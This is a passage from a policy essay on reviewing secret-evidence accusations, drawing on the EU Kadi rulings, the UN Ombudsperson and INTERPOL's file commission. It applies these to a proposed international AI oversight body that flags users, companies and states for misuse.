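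In September 2008 the Court of Justice of the European Union, which is separate from the European Court of Human Rights, overturned that ruling. It held that the EU must respect fundamental rights even when it carries out a UN decision, and that the EU should have told Kadi its reasons and given him a chance to reply. The judges left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could fix these failures.

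The UN committee then released a summary of its reasons, and in November the EU listed Kadi again. The summary alleged, for example, that on an al-Qaida financier's recommendation he had hired a man to run a charity's European offices. Kadi replied that many of the allegations were too general to rebut. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013), the European Commission, the EU's executive, said that the original evidence was in a confidential statement to the UN that it could not readily obtain. Kadi answered that the Commission had not tried to get it.

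In July 2013 the judges again decided for Kadi, although Britain and thirteen other governments had opposed him. They required each reason for the sanctions to have a "solid factual basis" and said they would disregard any reason if they were not shown enough evidence for it, according to European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013). Most of the reasons were specific enough for Kadi to answer, but nobody produced evidence for them after he denied them, as the law journal note *Commission v. Kadi* explains. The judges accepted that security might justify withholding evidence from Kadi, but not from the court. The UN had already lifted its own sanctions on him in 2012, according to FDD's *Europe's Top Court Rejects Sanctions Against Saudi Businessman* (2013).

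An AI body could easily repeat the EU's mistake. If European law required companies to cut off everyone the body named, a customer could challenge the measure, and a judge who saw no evidence would probably annul it. The body should therefore agree with the intelligence service on what a judge may see before it names anyone. The ruling would matter less if a company closed the account under its own terms of use, because the customer would then have to rely mainly on contract and consumer law.

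### The UN Ombudsperson

The Security Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson in December 2009, after the first of these two rulings. Anyone on the al-Qaida and Islamic State list can ask the Ombudsperson for a review, with no need for a lawyer or a set format, according to the Office's *For Future Petitioners*.

The Ombudsperson usually spends the first four to six months asking governments for information and supporting documents. Over the next two to four months, the Ombudsperson questions the petitioner, in person if possible, and writes a report recommending whether to keep the name on the list. If the report recommends removal, the name comes off 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all the members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the Security Council. A permanent member could veto the removal there.

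This rule is much stronger than the one it replaced in 2011, under which a single committee member could block a removal. But the procedure is slow. Five cases the committee decided between July 2024 and March 2025 each took 12.5 to 14 months.

The Ombudsperson relies on governments for access to classified information. They do not have to supply anything, and their confidentiality rules still apply to what they do supply. By March 2025 the office had 22 standing arrangements for access and one ad hoc arrangement (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur*, 2025). In two cases completed in the six months to September 2024, seven governments did not reply (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson*, 2024). In another case, a government said it would stop the Ombudsperson from meeting a petitioner in person, so the two spoke by video (UN Office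 of the Ombudsperson, 2021).

Since June 2024, petitioners have received a copy of the report with only security-sensitive passages removed. This is much better than the short summary they used to get, but they receive it after the committee has decided, so anyone who finds a mistake has to file a new petition with additional information.

By 28 March 2025 the committee had decided 105 cases through this procedure, granting 72 requests and refusing 33. It granted at least one more that June, according to the United Nations' *Le Comité des sanctions contre l'EIIL (Daech) et Al-Qaida retire une entrée* (2025). The success rate has fallen. Petitioners won 57 of the 74 cases decided by August 2018 (77%), according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Letter dated 8 August 2018 from the Ombudsperson addressed to the President* (2018). They won only 15 of the next 31 (48%). People with strong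 cases may have applied first, or governments may have begun to send better evidence.

The Ombudsperson asks whether there are good reasons to keep someone on the list today, so a person who did help al-Qaida but has since left can be removed. The number of these removals therefore doesn't show how many people were wrongly listed. Nobody formally reviews the original decision. Richard Malanjum, then the Ombudsperson, wrote in 2024 that a petitioner "has not been accorded due process at the time of his listing".

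Malanjum also complained about the office's lack of independence and money. He worked on a consultant's contract that depended on each UN budget, and in one case he had to postpone an interview because the UN could not pay for the trip. He gave notice of his resignation in March 2025. The office's mandate also has to be renewed, and the current one runs until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*. An AI body's reviewer would need a fixed term and a protected budget, since the governments that supply the accusations would also help pay for the review.

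### INTERPOL's file commission

INTERPOL, which passes information between national police forces, has a reviewer with stronger powers over a much larger set of files. At a country's request, INTERPOL can issue a red notice, which asks police worldwide to find a person and, where local law allows, arrest them pending extradition. INTERPOL's constitution forbids political cases, but governments have used red notices to pursue dissidents.

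People can complain to the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files. INTERPOL's member countries elect the Commission's members, who can inspect everything in the organisation's databases and carry out checks without a complaint. They can issue binding orders for INTERPOL to correct or delete a record. The Commission should answer a request to see a file within four months and a request to change or delete one within nine. In recent years it has received well over a thousand new requests a year, whereas the UN Ombudsperson accepted 112 in that office's first fifteen years.

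The Commission asks the country that supplied the data before showing any of it to the person concerned. The country can object on security grounds but should say whether it could release a summary instead. If the country gives no justification, the Commission still keeps the data secret but may take the lack of justification into account when deciding the case. This gives governments a reason to cooperate without forcing them to reveal a source.

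The Commission cannot search a national police force's files, so it may never see the evidence behind a notice. It also cannot be sure that every country has erased its copies of a deleted notice. In November 2018 police in Thailand detained Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer who had fled Bahrain and received refugee status in Australia, after Bahrain obtained a red notice for him. INTERPOL withdrew the notice within days, but Thailand held him until February. Similarly, an AI company might keep a customer on its blacklist after the body had cleared her. The body would need to record everyone who received the accusation, send each of them a correction, and ask them to confirm that they had acted on it.

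### Three ways to test secret evidence

In a hypothetical case, a hospital hires a security researcher in Uruguay to look for weaknesses in its network, and she uses an AI model to do it. She works from a rented server that a criminal gang had used until the previous week. A foreign intelligence service that is secretly watching the server sees the probing, mistakes her for a member of the gang and reports her account. The AI body names her to several companies, which cut her off.

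Her contract with the hospital and the receipt showing when she rented the server would clear her. The service wants to conceal that it was watching the server, because the gang may have moved to another one at the same rental company.

| | Summary | Cleared advocate | Independent reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the accused learns | The main accusation, without the source | Nothing beyond any summary | Whatever the reviewer and the service agree to release |
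| What the service risks | The accused may work out the source | One more person knows the secret | One more person or a small staff knows the secret |
| How an error comes to light | The accused supplies a missing fact | The advocate finds a weakness in the file | The reviewer compares the file with other records |
| What happens to the researcher | She can produce the contract, if the summary names the hospital | The advocate can question the link to the gang but cannot ask her about it | The reviewer can obtain both the contract and the receipt |

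A summary helps the accused only if it is specific. If she were told only that she had taken part in cyberattacks, she could do little but deny it, whereas if she were told the hospital and the dates, she could send the contract the same day. The service could probably disclose those details, since the hospital might have noticed the probing itself. But if the summary left out the server, she would not know to send the receipt, and the service might go on believing that the gang had got itself hired as a cover.

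A cleared advocate is a lawyer with a security clearance who reads the secret file and argues for the accused in a closed hearing. Britain and Canada use such lawyers in some immigration and security cases. In Britain the lawyer generally needs the court's permission to discuss the case with the accused after reading the file. The researcher's advocate would see the claim about the server but could not safely ask her when she had rented it. A careful advocate would interview her at length before reading the file and collect receipts for everything she had rented that year.

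An advocate whom both sides trusted would also be hard to find. An American service might accept only an American lawyer, whom the researcher had never met and might suspect of siding with the service. Countries outside close alliances have few lawyers with clearances that the large intelligence powers recognise.

An independent reviewer could check with the hospital and ask the rental company for records of fifty servers, to hide which one mattered. This is the best way to find the mistake about the gang, but it works only if the reviewer thinks of that possibility and the service hands over the whole file. A government that had made an embarrassing mistake might leave out the page that showed it.

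The AI body could guard against this by adopting the rule from the second *Kadi* ruling and ignoring any accusation whose evidence the reviewer could not see. Some intelligence services would then decline to report people, and some real attackers would keep their accounts. That trade-off is reasonable because the measures can deprive someone of their livelihood. A service could still warn a company informally and let its staff search the company's records for evidence.

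In most cases, it would work best to give the accused a specific summary of the evidence and let a reviewer see all of it, because the accused and the reviewer each know things the other does not. If a company stood to lose its supply of chips, which could put it out of business, a security-cleared advocate would be worth the extra expense and the exposure of the evidence to one more person.

### When there is no time for a hearing

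Intelligence services can argue that a hearing before any action would protect the guilty and leave victims exposed, because a cyberattack can be over in hours and a suspect who is warned can switch accounts. In 2008 the judges in *Kadi* accepted a similar argument about money, which a suspect could move if warned of a freeze. They allowed the EU to freeze funds before any hearing and to give its reasons at the time of the freeze or "as swiftly as possible" afterwards.

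The argument justifies acting quickly, but it is a poor reason to leave the measure in place without a review. A company could suspend an account at once. The reviewer could examine the secret report within three days, and the accused could receive a summary within a week. The suspension could end after 30 days unless the reviewer approved an extension, so delay by the intelligence service would help the accused.

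Fast review greatly reduces the harm to people wrongly suspended. In the earlier invented example, a tip supported by a search of a company's logs was right about 72% of the time. If companies suspended 100 accounts on evidence of that quality, 28 would belong to innocent people. Those people would lose a total of 84 days of service if they were all cleared in three days, but roughly 11,000 if review took about thirteen months, as the UN's does.

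Temporary measures can easily last for years. European governments told the court in the *Kadi* case that asset freezes were preventive and meant to be temporary, but Kadi spent about eleven years on the UN's list. Even a few days without the model can seriously harm a clinic or a small software firm that relies on it for all its work. In such cases the company could block only the dangerous functions, such as writing code to break into computers, and leave the rest running.

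Suspicious chip orders are usually less urgent than suspicious accounts, because a developer needs time to install chips and train a model on them. A seller can hold the shipment while the buyer answers, which is less dangerous than leaving an attacker's account open. An innocent buyer still loses time, and perhaps a contract.

The accused also has to know that a review exists. Within three working days of a UN listing, officials notify the country where the person is thought to live, according to the Charity & Security Network. Malanjum found that many listed people still knew nothing of the Ombudsperson, which might explain why so few applied. AI companies can usually email a customer directly. They should say that the suspension came from the international body and explain how to challenge it, because a notice that cited only the terms of use would send the customer to the wrong place.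 The reviewer could approve a short delay in sending the notice if secrecy was essential to catch an accomplice.

Restoring the account does not compensate the researcher for lost work. The body's legal immunity might stop her from suing it, and she would have little chance of suing a foreign intelligence service whose name she did not know. The treaty could set up a compensation fund, with each member paying more when its services sent careless accusations. But members might then send fewer accurate accusations too, so the extra charge should apply only when a service had skipped an obvious check.

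### When the accused is a state

A government accused of misuse can defend itself far better than the researcher can. It has diplomats and its own intelligence services, and it may sit on the board that judges it. It can also open a suspected building to inspectors, and if the body followed the IAEA's practice, the government would hear the questions before the board did.

Showing evidence to a government is also more dangerous. The researcher could probably do little with the dates of her own probing, but a government could compare the date of a leaked decision with the list of officials who attended the meeting, identify the informant and arrest them. This is a strong objection to Russia's demand that the IAEA disclose where its information came from. A summary for a government would therefore have to be vaguer, which would make an honest mistake harder to correct.

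A security-cleared advocate for the accused would be of little use, because neither the United States nor China would be likely to share its secrets with a lawyer the other trusted. A small panel from countries acceptable to both might work better. Its members could read the evidence at the embassy of the government that supplied it, take no copies, and report only whether it supported the accusation. If that government refused even this, the body should say publicly that nobody independent had checked the evidence.

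Quick temporary measures are also harder to apply to a state. No company can suspend access for a government that runs its own models, and stopping chip exports to a whole country would hurt hospitals and universities that had done nothing wrong.

Many cases would involve a company accused of secretly working for its government. The government might be unwilling to defend the company, or might defend it by refusing to answer questions. The company should therefore be able to petition the reviewer directly, as people on the UN's list can. Malanjum insisted that petitioners act for themselves, without needing their government's help. A company could then show its records to clear its name even if its government had refused an inspection, though in some countries its managers would risk prison.
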